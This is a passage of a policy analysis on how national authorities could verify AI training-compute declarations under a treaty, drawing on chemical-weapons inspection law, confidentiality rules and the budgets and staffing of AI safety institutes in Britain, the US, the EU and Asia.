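For a challenge inspection, the minister can declare any premises in Australia an inspection site. Inspectors then have 84 hours, which the minister can extend. They may copy documents, question staff and watch vehicles leave. They may also operate electronic equipment if the national inspector reasonably believes that this will not damage it. At the most sensitive declared plants, OPCW inspectors may install continuous monitoring equipment. Similar equipment in a data centre could record chip utilisation during a run, which would prevent later disputes about it.

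Australia's Act has another provision that would suit an AI treaty between two rivals. If another state doubts Australia's compliance, the two governments can arrange a joint visit at which the other state's inspectors accompany the Australians. However, the occupier must agree, so a company could refuse the visit.

Under Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996, a minister, not a judge, authorises treaty inspections. The authorisation describes the area and names the inspectors, who then have the rights of access set out in the Convention. A British escort goes with them and can ask the police for help, and the police may use reasonable force. In the test case, a minister could sign the authorisation on Monday afternoon. The weakness is that a minister who wanted to protect the company could choose not to sign it.

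The American Act of 1998 protects owners more. The government must first ask for consent, which the owner can refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials apply for an administrative warrant, and the judge checks that the treaty covers the plant and that the OPCW selected it properly. If the owner of a private site refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that it will find evidence of a violation.

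### The constitutional rule on business searches

Congress had little choice about including warrants. In 1975 a federal safety inspector asked to inspect Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner refused because the inspector had no warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court agreed with the owner that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes. But the Court said the agency could get a warrant without evidence against the particular firm, by showing that it had chosen the firm under a general and neutral inspection plan.

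The US government can inspect some closely regulated industries without a warrant. The Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996), by a government arms control lawyer writing under a pseudonym, lists the conditions the Supreme Court had set by 1987. The industry must have a history of extensive regulation, the government must have a substantial interest in searching without a warrant, and the rules must limit the time, place and scope of a search much as a warrant would. The lawyer doubted that even the chemical industry qualified. Data centres that train AI models have a much shorter history of regulation, so a US authority would probably need warrants to inspect them.

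The same article, which is openly hostile to the treaty, objects that foreign inspectors who decide what to search are exercising federal power, although they answer to no American official. It concedes that a judge with a real right to refuse the warrant might meet this objection, and predicts that a system of searches without warrants could spend years in the courts. Two years after the article, Congress gave judges a role, and international inspectors have visited commercial plants under that system since May 2000. An AI developer with much more to lose than a chemical company might still raise the objection.

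American law therefore gives the drafters of an AI treaty a reason to make every large data centre subject to routine inspection. Officials could then ask for an administrative warrant on the grounds that inspectors had picked the site at random, or that all runs near the threshold get a visit. If the treaty allowed visits only on suspicion, and Congress copied the 1998 Act, the government would need probable cause. The evidence might come from another state's intelligence service, which would probably not want an American court to see it.

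### What entry would yield

Inspectors inside a data centre can count the machines, read their serial numbers and see how much electricity the building uses. The owner normally keeps the records of power, cooling and visitors, but the tenant that rents the machines controls most of the records of what they computed.

In the test case, the authority could probably confirm from the owner's meters that about 20,000 chips were busy for 90 days. It could not tell from the meters whether the chips averaged 30 or 40 per cent of full speed, because power use does not follow useful computation that closely. To find that out, it needs the records that the machines or the developer's software kept during the run.

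Those records would fit on a portable drive. If software noted each chip's activity once a minute, the run would produce about 2.6 billion entries, or roughly 260 gigabytes at 100 bytes each. Officials could take the records away without seizing the machines, which other customers might be using by then.

The records may be stored in another country, however. British law partly deals with this, because a data protection warrant covers information that officials can view using equipment on the premises, and an Ofcom warrant covers electronic information accessible from there. If a technician in Slough can open a file stored in Oregon, Ofcom's officials could demand a copy. But if the developer's staff work elsewhere and nobody in the building can log in to its storage, officials could not get the records this way. A developer might arrange its systems like this for ordinary security reasons.

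Encryption causes a similar problem. Both British warrants let officials demand a legible copy, which works if someone on the premises has the key. A data centre's night staff rarely have a tenant's keys, and they would have a reasonable excuse for not unlocking the records. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, British officials who have lawfully obtained encrypted material can order a key holder to unlock it. That would help only if the key holder were within reach of a British court.

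Some powers let an authority inspect data without entering premises. Section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* allows Ofcom to make a platform show officials, remotely and in real time, how its algorithms work or what a test produces. Ofcom can also require information from anyone who appears to hold it or be able to generate it. A similar power in an AI law would cover the developer's foreign parent company and the data centre's owner, although the parent might ignore the demand if it had no British assets to lose. Live access would be most useful while a model was still training. After that, the authority would have to rely on whatever records the company had kept.

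### What an AI inspection law could borrow

Ofcom's schedule has the best definition of the premises that can be entered. It covers premises that a provider is *using* for its service, whoever owns them, so an AI version would include a rented hall in someone else's data centre. It also covers data accessible from the premises. The Digital Services Act's requirement for recorded explanations would also be useful, because raw utilisation logs are hard to interpret without an explanation of what the software counted as work.

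Australia's Act allows entry on the ground that the treaty requires an inspection. On that ground, the authority could apply for a warrant immediately, without accusing the company of anything. The law should let the magistrate waive notice, as British data protection law does in urgent cases, and require a decision within a day or so.

None of these laws requires a developer to keep training-run records where an inspector can read them. An AI law would have to require the developer to store a copy in the country where the run took place and to name someone there who can unlock it. It would also need a rule for the data centre's other customers, such as one confining inspectors to the halls and records of the tenant under inspection unless the magistrate allowed wider access.

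The largest addition is the right to bring in foreign inspectors, which existing regulatory law comes close to providing in two places. Officials with an Ofcom warrant may take along anyone they think necessary, and that person can use the officials' powers under their supervision. A treaty inspector could perhaps enter this way, but only to help with Ofcom's own investigation. Under Article 62 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can give investigative powers to visiting staff from another EU country's authority, provided its own officials are present. Those visitors enforce the same regulation as their hosts, whereas treaty inspectors would work for an organisation that may later find the host state in breach.

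An AI law should therefore name the international inspectorate and give its staff their own right to enter and examine, accompanied by a national official, as Australia's does. It should also require the authority to apply for a warrant by a deadline, such as within a day of the treaty organisation's request. Under the Australian Act, a national inspector "may" apply, and although the Act ties the use of its powers to the Convention, it sets no deadline. A government that wanted to hide a run could let the five days pass without applying.

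## Whether the authority can hold and pass on company secrets

International inspectors with a right to enter a data centre could learn secrets that would be very valuable to the developer's rivals. A developer will cooperate more readily if it trusts the authority to protect those secrets. But the authority must also be able to share some of them with the treaty organisation, and most secrecy laws do not provide for that.

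### What a developer would fear

Model weights are the most obvious secret to protect, but training methods are nearly as valuable. Maienza's *Trade Secrets in the AI Era* notes that an AI company's advantage often lies in how it trains its systems, not in its source code, so developers increasingly protect their work as trade secrets.

Even a compute total can reveal useful information to a rival. If the rival needs 10²⁶ operations to train a model of a certain quality, and learns that the developer needed only 5 × 10²⁵, it knows that some method halves the compute required. The location of a run is also sensitive, because thieves and saboteurs could use it to find the weights. A developer would also want to hide any known way around its model's safeguards until it had fixed the problem, and the data centre's owner would want to protect its customer list.

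An official could leak these secrets, or a hacker could steal them. A journalist or competitor could obtain them lawfully through a freedom of information request. The authority could also share them with another part of government, which might use them against the company. American developers have a recent reason to fear this, because the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic followed a report of a way around one model's safeguards. The Commerce bureau that collects chemical declarations also administers export controls, so a developer might hesitate to tell it about a weakness.

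### American secrecy law

The main American law against leaks is the Trade Secrets Act, which covers staff at CAISI, the Commerce Department and every other federal agency. It forbids them to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or finances "to any extent not authorized by law". Offenders must be removed from their jobs and face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. Prosecutors have to prove that the employee knew a law, regulation or official agency policy forbade the disclosure, according to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived page from a manual for prosecutors.

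Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), agencies may withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Companies once had to show that release would probably cause them substantial competitive harm. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, they generally need to show only that they keep the information private and gave it to the government on an assurance of privacy. A developer could probably protect most of a declaration on that basis, and could sue if an agency decided to publish it anyway.

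Cooperative research and development agreements, which federal laboratories often use to work with companies, can add protection. The statute behind them forbids an agency to disclose trade secrets that the company supplies, and lets the agency withhold some of the joint results for up to five years. NIST announced CAISI's agreements of May 2026 without saying whether they took this form or giving any confidentiality terms. It did say that evaluators from other agencies give feedback through a joint group, the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements may therefore keep a company's secrets from the public but still let many officials learn them.

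The June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is only slightly more specific. It makes the government's early access to models subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted at the time that the government had yet to say what legal protections it would offer. The order also creates no right that a company can enforce in court, so if officials mishandled a model, its developer would have to rely on other statutes or any agreement it had signed.

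### Secrecy law in Europe, Britain and China

Article 78 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, binds the European Commission (including the EU AI Office), national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act. They must protect trade secrets and source code, with exceptions for cases such as whistleblowing in the public interest. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary", must secure it against hackers, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The article does not expressly stop the Commission from using a developer's information for other purposes, such as a competition case, although other EU rules may restrict this.

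Article 78 sets no penalty for breaches. The EU treaties bind EU officials to professional secrecy, and the Commission can dismiss those who break it. A company can claim compensation if the Union unlawfully causes it damage. National officials are subject to their own country's law, which in Germany allows up to a year in prison for revealing a company's secret without authority. Under the EU's rules on public access to documents, the Commission must normally refuse a request if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest requires it.

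UK AISI has no statute of its own on handling company secrets, so its staff work under general law. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, officials who make damaging disclosures about security, defence or international relations face up to two years in prison, but a leaked training method might fall outside those fields. The National Security Act 2023 covers trade secrets, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, but only where the offence is connected with a foreign power. If an official leaked a secret to a competitor or a newspaper without such a connection, the developer's main remedy would be to sue for breach of confidence. The court could award damages or forbid further disclosure, but could not impose a prison sentence for the breach.

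British freedom of information law exempts material that a company supplied in confidence, if publishing it would give the company grounds to sue. A separate exemption covers trade secrets and commercial interests, but officials must weigh the case for secrecy against the public interest in disclosure. These exemptions give reasonable protection, although an AI developer might prefer the more definite rule that covers chemical companies. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to disclose information about a business obtained under the Act, except for the purposes of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Parliament could apply the same rule to an AI authority with a few lines of legislation.

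In China, the filing rules of 2022 and 2023 require officials to keep commercial secrets confidential. The penalties are in the Criminal Law, which allows up to three years in prison for a serious infringement of commercial secrets and up to ten for an especially serious one. Unlawfully giving such secrets to an organisation abroad carries up to five years, or more in serious cases. An official who sent a developer's records to an international inspectorate without clear authority would therefore risk a longer sentence than one who leaked them to a Chinese competitor. China's regulations on open government information also restrict the release of commercial secrets. These laws would do little to stop other parts of the Chinese state from using what the CAC had collected.

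### How the chemical treaty protects what it collects

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers the transfer of secrets in an annex, which has the same legal force as its articles, according to the US government's analysis. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the organisation may request only the minimum information it needs, and must treat information as confidential if the state that supplied it says so. A supplement to the OPCW's handbook on declarations (OPCW, 2008) adds that the state has the final say on how to deliver the information.

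The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) sets out three levels of classification. Information is "restricted" if its release would harm a state or company, "protected" if it could cause substantial damage, and "highly protected" if it would cause serious damage. Highly protected information includes detailed customer lists. A state may not use any of these labels to conceal a violation.

The annex also lets a plant keep sensitive documents locked up on its own premises when inspectors need them only for that plant. Inspectors may not record anything they see that is irrelevant to the treaty, and their report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. These rules would suit AI well, because inspectors could examine utilisation logs and training code in a locked room at the data centre and leave with only the average utilisation and the compute total. However, nobody at headquarters could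 recheck the calculation later without another visit.

OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards. In AI, a training method might be out of date long before the five years ended. A bigger problem would be the OPCW's duty to notify a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that state. An AI inspectorate with the same rule could not bring in a new specialist within the test case's five days, so it could send only people it had already put forward.

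AI developers may object most to other governments seeing their declarations. The annex requires the OPCW to provide states' declarations routinely to the other members, because members want to check that the others comply. If an AI treaty did the same, the American and Chinese governments would receive the compute totals of each other's developers. Each would have to keep them confidential, but a government with its own AI companies to support might find that hard. The negotiators could reduce the risk by letting other states see only whether a run was above or below the threshold.

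### Who pays for a leak

If OPCW staff leak a secret, the Director-General must investigate and punish them, and can waive their immunity from prosecution in serious cases. But the annex exempts the organisation itself from liability, so a company could not sue it over the leak of a valuable process.

Congress responded by making the American government liable instead. Under the 1998 implementing Act, a company can sue the United States over an OPCW inspector's conduct, and the government cannot claim sovereign immunity. A company claiming that inspectors took its property must give a year's notice, during which the national authority has to seek redress through diplomacy. The company then has to produce initial evidence that an inspector took or revealed its information without permission. If it does, the government has to disprove the claim.

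The Act also tries to deter the leak and recover the money. A foreign inspector whose conduct makes the United States liable faces at least ten years of sanctions, including a ban on loans from American banks. A government that knowingly encouraged the leak faces at least five years, though the president can waive sanctions on a government for national security reasons. These threats might deter an inspector from a small country, but they would do less to deter a rival power that wanted a frontier model's training methods and was already under American export controls.

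An AI version of the Act would expose the Treasury to much larger claims, since the secrets behind one model could be worth billions of dollars. Congress might limit compensation. Developers would object, but they would still be better off than under the treaty annex alone.

### One declaration on its way to the inspectorate

The company in the test case reports 30 per cent utilisation and so declares 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations at a named data centre. If the data centre is in Virginia and Congress has not yet passed an implementing law, CAISSI may receive both facts voluntarily but have no clear right to forward them. An official who forwarded them could break the Trade Secrets Act. The agency could not solve this by writing its own rule, because the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that such a rule needs authority from Congress. Under the Defense Production Act, too, if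 the company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not disclose its answers unless the president finds that withholding them would harm national defence.

The figures could go to the inspectorate the same day if the company consented, but a company with something to hide is unlikely to consent.

A law modelled on the 1998 Act would remove the obstacle. Under the Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, confidential information "shall be disclosed" to the OPCW's staff or to other member states in accordance with the Convention. The developer would file its compute total and the data centre's address with the Commerce Department. Commerce has already identified which boxes on its forms for chemical companies are for confidential information, so companies need not mark each one, according to BIS's rule *Confidential Business Information*. The Act's definition of confidential information includes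 quantities of chemicals but not computing operations, so Congress would have to add the latter. The definition does not mention a plant's address either, though a company could argue that it was a trade secret.

Commerce would check the declaration, and the State Department would send it to the inspectorate. American policy is to label all facility information in chemical declarations "protected", so the compute total and the address would probably both get that label. The inspectorate would then limit access to staff who needed the information and, as far as possible, store it in a form that did not identify the data centre. The 1998 Act has no waiting period for this transfer, so the declaration could reach the inspectorate within the five days.

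If Congress copied the confidentiality rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, a developer would have stronger protection against leaks than the Trade Secrets Act gives it. Under the chemical weapons law, an American official or OPCW employee who wilfully discloses confidential information can go to prison for up to five years. But the developer would have less protection from the rest of the government, because the same law requires officials to share confidential information with other federal agencies that need it to enforce any law. A compute total that the developer reported could end up in an export control case. Congress could limit such sharing to serious crimes if it wanted developers to report candidly.

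In Frankfurt, the EU AI Office could obtain the compute total with an Article 91 request. It would have more difficulty getting the address, since a developer could argue that the building where it trained a model is not strictly necessary to judge the model's risks. Passing either one to an international inspectorate would be harder still. Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" that have agreed to protect it, but the inspectorate is not a third country's regulator, so the article gives the Office no clear basis for sending it anything.

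If the EU had joined the treaty, the Commission could argue that international agreements bind the EU's institutions and rank above ordinary EU legislation. The argument is good, but the developer could still challenge it in court while the five days ran out. Amending Article 78 to name the inspectorate would be safer. The amendment should also cover deletion, because the Office might want to keep the figures after its AI Act inquiry had ended, to compare them with a later declaration.

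### Secrecy and public accountability

Officials will want to keep as much as possible secret, for good reasons. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, the explanation that accompanies Article 78, says confidentiality is needed for "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. Companies will also volunteer less information if they expect it to be published. Publishing a safety weakness too early could also help criminals exploit it.

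The argument for openness is that the public cannot otherwise tell whether the authority does its job, for example whether its engineers spent three days checking the logs or it forwarded a false utilisation figure unchecked. Secrecy also gives officials more freedom to change the rules. Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the classified threshold in the June order could let the government widen or narrow its reviews without public notice. CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports, which has already made its work harder to judge.

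Companies may also claim secrecy for too much. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists trade secrecy claims as one difficulty in enforcing the AI Act. American chemical companies face a modest check on such claims. They must explain how disclosure would harm their competitive position if they claim secrecy for information not usually treated as secret.

Congress has protected treaty information from disclosure in two ways. A 2006 law exempts from FOIA everything the government receives under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives nuclear inspectors wider access, according to the U.S. Code. The chemical weapons law exempts only confidential business information and allows disclosure in the national interest, normally after the company gets 30 days' notice and, if it objects, a hearing. That law also gives congressional committees access if either the chair or the senior minority-party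 member requests it in writing, so the majority party cannot block the minority's access.

The chemical approach is better for AI, because compute totals become less sensitive with time and the public has a strong interest in knowing whether the largest developers keep to a treaty. An authority could publish the number of declarations and inspections each year, as Britain's chemical weapons authority publishes its inspections, and release compute totals after perhaps two years. It should disclose a confirmed violation much sooner. The developer might object that this reveals the size of its model to competitors, but the treaty's secrecy rules should not protect a run that the treaty forbids.

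## Whether the bodies have enough staff and money

Whether a body can check declarations in time depends on how many people it employs, what it can pay them, and how much work the treaty creates. Few officials understand training runs, and strict secrecy rules further limit who may handle a declaration.

### What each body has now

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes more about its resources than most of its counterparts. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, with further teams for policy, operations and strategy. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a total of roughly 100 employees. The institute's own count is probably more reliable, and it implies a total somewhat above 100.

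The £66 million was the budget planned for last financial year, 2025/26. For each of the next four years, the institute's parent department planned £60 million, enough to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). That amount will buy a little less each year as prices and salaries rise.

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI, and the Budget confirmed it a few days later, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The Treasury did not say how many years the money covers, although the same announcement gives three years for a grant to another institute. UK AISI will have about £100 million a year in total if the new money covers three years, or £84 million a year if it covers five.

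CAISI has far less money than its British counterpart. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts this at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. That matches the £60 million plan, which is about $80 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. With £100 million a year, the British institute would have about 13 times as much as CAISI.

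Some reports give larger sums for AI work in 2026 at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but these probably cover more than the centre. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre as one of three AI programmes, alongside its Information Technology Laboratory's research and a programme for NIST's own use of AI. The $10 million is therefore the right figure for judging the centre as a candidate authority.

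Figures for the other bodies are older and harder to compare. The European Commission planned for 140 staff when it launched the EU AI Office in 2024, and in 2025 it reported more than 125, including lawyers, economists and administrators. The Japanese government said in late 2025 that its institute had about 30 people and should grow to about 200. South Korea planned for about 30 staff when it opened its institute in November 2024.

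Canada, Singapore and India have announced multi-year funding. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years, of which C$27 million was for a research programme run by CIFAR, a research charity. Singapore's S$50 million went to the university centre that later became its institute, and also pays for research on other kinds of digital trust. India's 2024 AI plan allocated about ₹205 million (then about $2.5 million) over five years to the programme under which its institute now works.

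In the table, a dash means that no reliable public figure is to hand.

| Body | Money per year | Multi-year money | Technical staff | Total staff | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £60m | £240m to 2029/30, plus £120m with no stated period | More than 100 | – | 2025, DSIT; 2026, HM Treasury and AI Security Institute |
| CAISSI | Up to $10m | – | – | – | 2026, Roll Call |
| EU AI Office | – | – | – | More than 125 | 2025, European Commission |
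| Japan | – | – | – | About 30 | 2025, Japanese government |
| South Korea | – | – | – | About 30 planned | 2024, South Korean government |
| Singapore | – | S$50m for the host centre | – | – | 2022, Singaporean government |
| Canada | C$10m on average | C$50m over five years | – | – | 2024, Canadian government |
| India | ₹41m on average | ₹205m over five years | – | – | 2024, Indian government |

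Only UK AISI gives a separate figure for technical staff. In an August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, it also calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team working on the risks of advanced AI. If that is right, every other body in the table has fewer people who could check a utilisation figure.

### Estimating the work

There seems to be no published estimate of how many people a national authority for AI would need. A rough estimate is still possible, because the work consists mainly of visiting sites and reading declarations:

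Person-days per year = S × I × (T × D + P) + N × R

S is the number of sites, and I is the number of inspections at each site per year. T is the number of officials the authority sends to an inspection, D is the number of days they spend there, and P is the person-days of preparation and reporting. N is the number of declarations, and R is the person-days needed to review one.

Some of these values come from chemical inspections. A routine visit under the Chemical Weapons Convention lasts up to 24 or 96 hours, depending on the type of plant, unless both sides agree to extend it. The Convention allows at most two such visits a year to the same site. The OPCW's industry teams usually have a few inspectors. The estimate uses teams of three and five and assumes that the authority sends one official for each international inspector.

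| Quantity | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections per site (I) | 1 | 2 | The high value is the Convention's limit |
| Officials at each inspection (T) | 3 | 5 | Assumption, based on small OPCW teams |
| Days on site (D) | 1 | 4 | The Convention's 24 and 96 hours |
| Preparation and reporting (P) | 5 | 20 | Assumption |
| Declarations per site | 4 | 4 | Quarterly, as in the American proposal of 2024 |
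| Review of each declaration (R) | 2 | 5 | Assumption |
| Sites in a state with many (S) | 50 | 200 | Assumption |
| Sites in a state with few (S) | 2 | 10 | Assumption |

For a state with many large data centres, the low case is 50 × 1 × (3 × 1 + 5) + 200 × 2, or 800 person-days a year. At 220 working days per person, that is fewer than four full-time staff. The high case is 200 × 2 × (5 × 4 + 20) + 800 × 5, or 20,000 person-days, which is about 91 staff.

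A state with few data centres needs much less staff time. In the low case it needs 32 person-days (2 × 1 × 8 + 8 × 2), about seven weeks' work for one person. In the high case it needs 1,000 person-days (10 × 2 × 40 + 40 × 5), the work of between four and five staff.

The high case needs 91 staff and the low case 4 because the high case has four times as many sites and each site takes about six times as much work. Negotiators would control much of that difference. If they allowed one visit to each site every two years instead of two visits a year, the high case would fall to 36 staff. Britain's five OPCW inspections in 2025 suggest that chemical plants get even fewer visits. An AI treaty might need more frequent visits because a data centre can finish one training run and start another within a few months.

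Most of the 91 staff would not need to be AI specialists. An inspection team also needs people to escort the inspectors, keep records and deal with the owner's lawyers. If each team of five includes one engineer who can read utilisation logs, and engineers review all the declarations, then in the high case engineers would spend 1,600 person-days at sites and 4,000 at their desks. That would require about 25 engineers.

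### How the estimate compares with the bodies

UK AISI could supply 25 engineers, but they would be up to a quarter of its technical staff, and it would have to drop some of its model testing or recruit replacements. Britain probably has too few large data centres to need that many. Under the same assumptions, a state with few sites would need only one or two engineers even in the high case, and losing them would barely affect the institute's work.

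For CAISI, the comparison depends on what a specialist costs. The highest salary in UK AISI's advertisement is £145,000, and the employer's pension contribution adds about £21,600. Together they come to about $224,000 before office costs and payroll taxes, so $250,000 is a reasonable round figure for a senior post. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million budget would pay for 40 people and nothing else. The low case would take a tenth of the budget. The high case would cost almost $23 million, which is more than even the $20 million a year that the House bill would authorise for 2027 to 2032.

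Jay Obernolte, who wrote the bill, called that amount "insufficient" for the centre's existing responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, Roll Call reports. He withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. Congress would still have to appropriate the money even if it authorised $100 million. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News. This is encouraging for the centre's model testing, but developers might lobby less eagerly for a budget that paid for inspections of their data centres.

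The EU AI Office has more staff than the high case requires, but it already has a law to enforce and programmes to run. The Commission's staff total also does not show how many are engineers. Japan's institute at its 2025 size could handle the low case for a state with many data centres, but would need to triple in size for the high case. South Korea's institute would be in much the same position if it has reached its planned size.

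An annual total also doesn't show how many staff the authority needs in its busiest weeks. In the high case, one inspection takes 40 person-days, including preparation. In the test case, the authority has only five days for everything, so it would need eight people working on nothing else, or 24 if the treaty organisation asked about three sites in the same week. The problem is worse for a state with few data centres, which may have too little work over the year for one full-time official but suddenly need a whole team. Such a state could keep a list of officials in other departments who have the right training and clearance, and call on them when a question arrives.

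CAISI already borrows experts in a similar way. Its taskforce on national security testing includes the NSA, the homeland security and energy departments and the National Institutes of Health, and it works with outside research groups such as RAND and METR, according to NIST. This may help explain how CAISI could complete more than 40 evaluations with $10 million. Outside researchers would be less useful for checking declarations, though, because they would need clearance and a legal right to see a company's figures.

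### Skills, clearance and pay

The people these institutes have recruited may not have the skills a treaty authority would need. UK AISI's advertisement is for its cyber and autonomy team, which builds simulated computer networks for models to attack. Someone good at this work may never have run a large cluster of chips and may not know what is missing from its logs. A data centre engineer would know, and might be easier to recruit because many industries employ them. The authority would still want a few people who had trained large models, to examine disputed figures.

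Technical AI staff are expensive. Most of UK AISI's pay offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, and the institute reaches the upper figure only by adding an allowance of about £70,000 to a basic salary of about £75,000. To pay that much, it has placed the job outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff. The British maximum is worth about $195,000, while American developers were already advertising basic salaries above $300,000, plus shares, for research engineers in 2025. The main federal pay scale in the United States also stops just short of $200,000, although agencies have some special powers to pay more.

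Money could close part of this gap. Doubling the top salary for 25 engineers would cost UK AISI about £3.6 million a year, or 6 per cent of its planned £60 million. The larger difficulty is that ministers would have to defend paying an engineer far more than the officials who run departments. Pay is also not the only obstacle, since rigid promotion structures frustrate some staff in the British public sector, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

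Security clearance further reduces the number of eligible applicants. The job UK AISI advertised requires a clearance for which applicants should normally have lived in Britain for five years. UK AISI says it may be able to hire people of any nationality, so a French engineer who has long lived in Britain could qualify more easily than a British one just back from ten years in California. GovInsider says the process is slow and can prevent experts without that residency history from sharing what they know in classified settings. An authority that guarded model weights would probably need stricter vetting than an institute that only tests models.

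Slow hiring matters more when people leave often. If engineers in the 25 posts stayed for two years on average and each replacement took six months to find and clear, the authority would have to replace about ten a year, and about five posts would be empty at any time. CAISSI, which lost two directors within months in 2026, may find it especially hard to persuade people that a job there will last. In its March presentation, NIST asked its advisory committee how to recruit AI researchers faster.

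UK AISI may even have to compete for staff with other parts of the British government. According to Professional Security, the October Budget gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control, and £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for software vulnerabilities. Both will need many of the same people as UK AISI.

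### Computing

Checking a declaration takes very little computing power, because an ordinary computer could add up the utilisation logs. Testing a model takes much more, especially if the model works on a task for days or testers repeat a task hundreds of times. UK AISI has priority access to publicly funded computers worth more than £1.5 billion. Other researchers also use these national facilities, so their value should not be added to the institute's budget.

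An authority might need powerful computers to repeat part of a training run and compare the result with the developer's records. Repeating 1 per cent of the run in the test case would take 432,000 chip-hours. At $2.31 per chip-hour, which puts the whole run at $100 million, the check would cost about $1 million, a tenth of CAISSI's annual budget. The developer could instead run the check on its own machines while officials watched, which would save the authority this money and keep the weights on the developer's premises. But officials would then have to be sure the developer had not tampered with the machines.

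Companies may also offer the government free computing. OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in credits for their models, according to HM Treasury. Accepting credits is riskier for a national authority than for a research laboratory, because the authority might hesitate to accuse a company whose credits it needs to continue its work.

### Whether money or expertise runs out first

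UK AISI is more likely to run short of people than money. Even if all of its first 100 technical staff earned the top advertised salary, their pay and pensions would cost less than £17 million of its £60 million. The extra £120 million will help only as far as the institute can find people to hire. Japan's institute is probably in the same position, since the government wants to increase its staff from 30 to 200 and private companies want to hire many of the same people.

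If the treaty required frequent inspections, CAISSI's first limit would be money, because the United States has so many large data centres. If Congress paid for the 91 posts, the main obstacle to filling the 25 engineering posts would be the federal pay scale. The EU AI Office may be limited by its number of posts before it is limited by money or pay, since it cannot hire an engineer until the Union's annual budget provides for the post.

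Canada has about C$4.6 million a year left after its research programme, which would pay for about 13 specialists at the American cost per head. That is enough for the high case in a state with few data centres, if the specialists do nothing else. South Korea's planned 30 staff would also be enough for such a state, so both countries would probably run short of cleared specialists before they ran short of money. The same is true of Singapore because it is small, although its S$50 million was not meant for inspections. India's institute would run short of money first. Its programme's ₹205 million is roughly half a million dollars a year, which, even at lower Indian salaries, would not pay for many engineers who could work for an American developer instead.

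## Whether other countries' institutes could serve: Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and India

Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and India all have AI safety institutes, but a national authority needs legal powers as well as staff, and none of these institutes can itself order a company to hand over a record. Whether each could serve as a national authority therefore depends on the ministry or regulator behind it and on the laws that body can use.

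### Japan

The Japanese government opened its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The IPA also runs the national examinations for IT engineers and collects reports of software flaws. The institute has published guides on how to evaluate AI systems and how to attack them to find weaknesses. The guides are voluntary and help companies test their own products.

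The law behind the institute is equally lenient. Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, aims to promote AI research and use as a foundation for the country's economic development, according to the Cabinet Office's outline of the bill. It set up an AI Strategy Headquarters led by the prime minister. Article 7 requires companies that use AI in their business to cooperate with government measures, and Article 16 has the government study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and respond with guidance and advice. The Act sets no penalty for companies that fail to cooperate or to follow the guidance.

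Japanese companies often follow official guidance even when they don't have to, because they expect to deal with the same ministry again. But Japan's Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials to treat a company unfavourably for declining guidance, as a foreign developer with good lawyers would know.

METI is a stronger candidate than the institute at its agency, the IPA. Export control law lets METI demand reports and enter premises, though only to enforce controls on trade. Another of its agencies, the National Institute of Technology and Evaluation, sends staff to inspect chemical plants for METI and accompanies OPCW inspectors on their visits. The Diet, Japan's parliament, could follow that precedent and give the IPA a similar job for data centres. The IPA's staff, unlike the chemical agency's, are not civil servants, so the Diet might want to give the IPA's inspectors official status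 first.

The objection to METI is that it also pays for Japanese AI development. Since 2024, its GENIAC programme has subsidised computing for companies that train large models. As the national authority, METI would have to check how much computing those companies had used.

### South Korea

South Korea's institute looks much like Japan's. It opened in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory under the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that the country had no AI law at the time. The law now gives the institute a legal basis, in Article 12, and the task of researching AI risks, but no power over companies.

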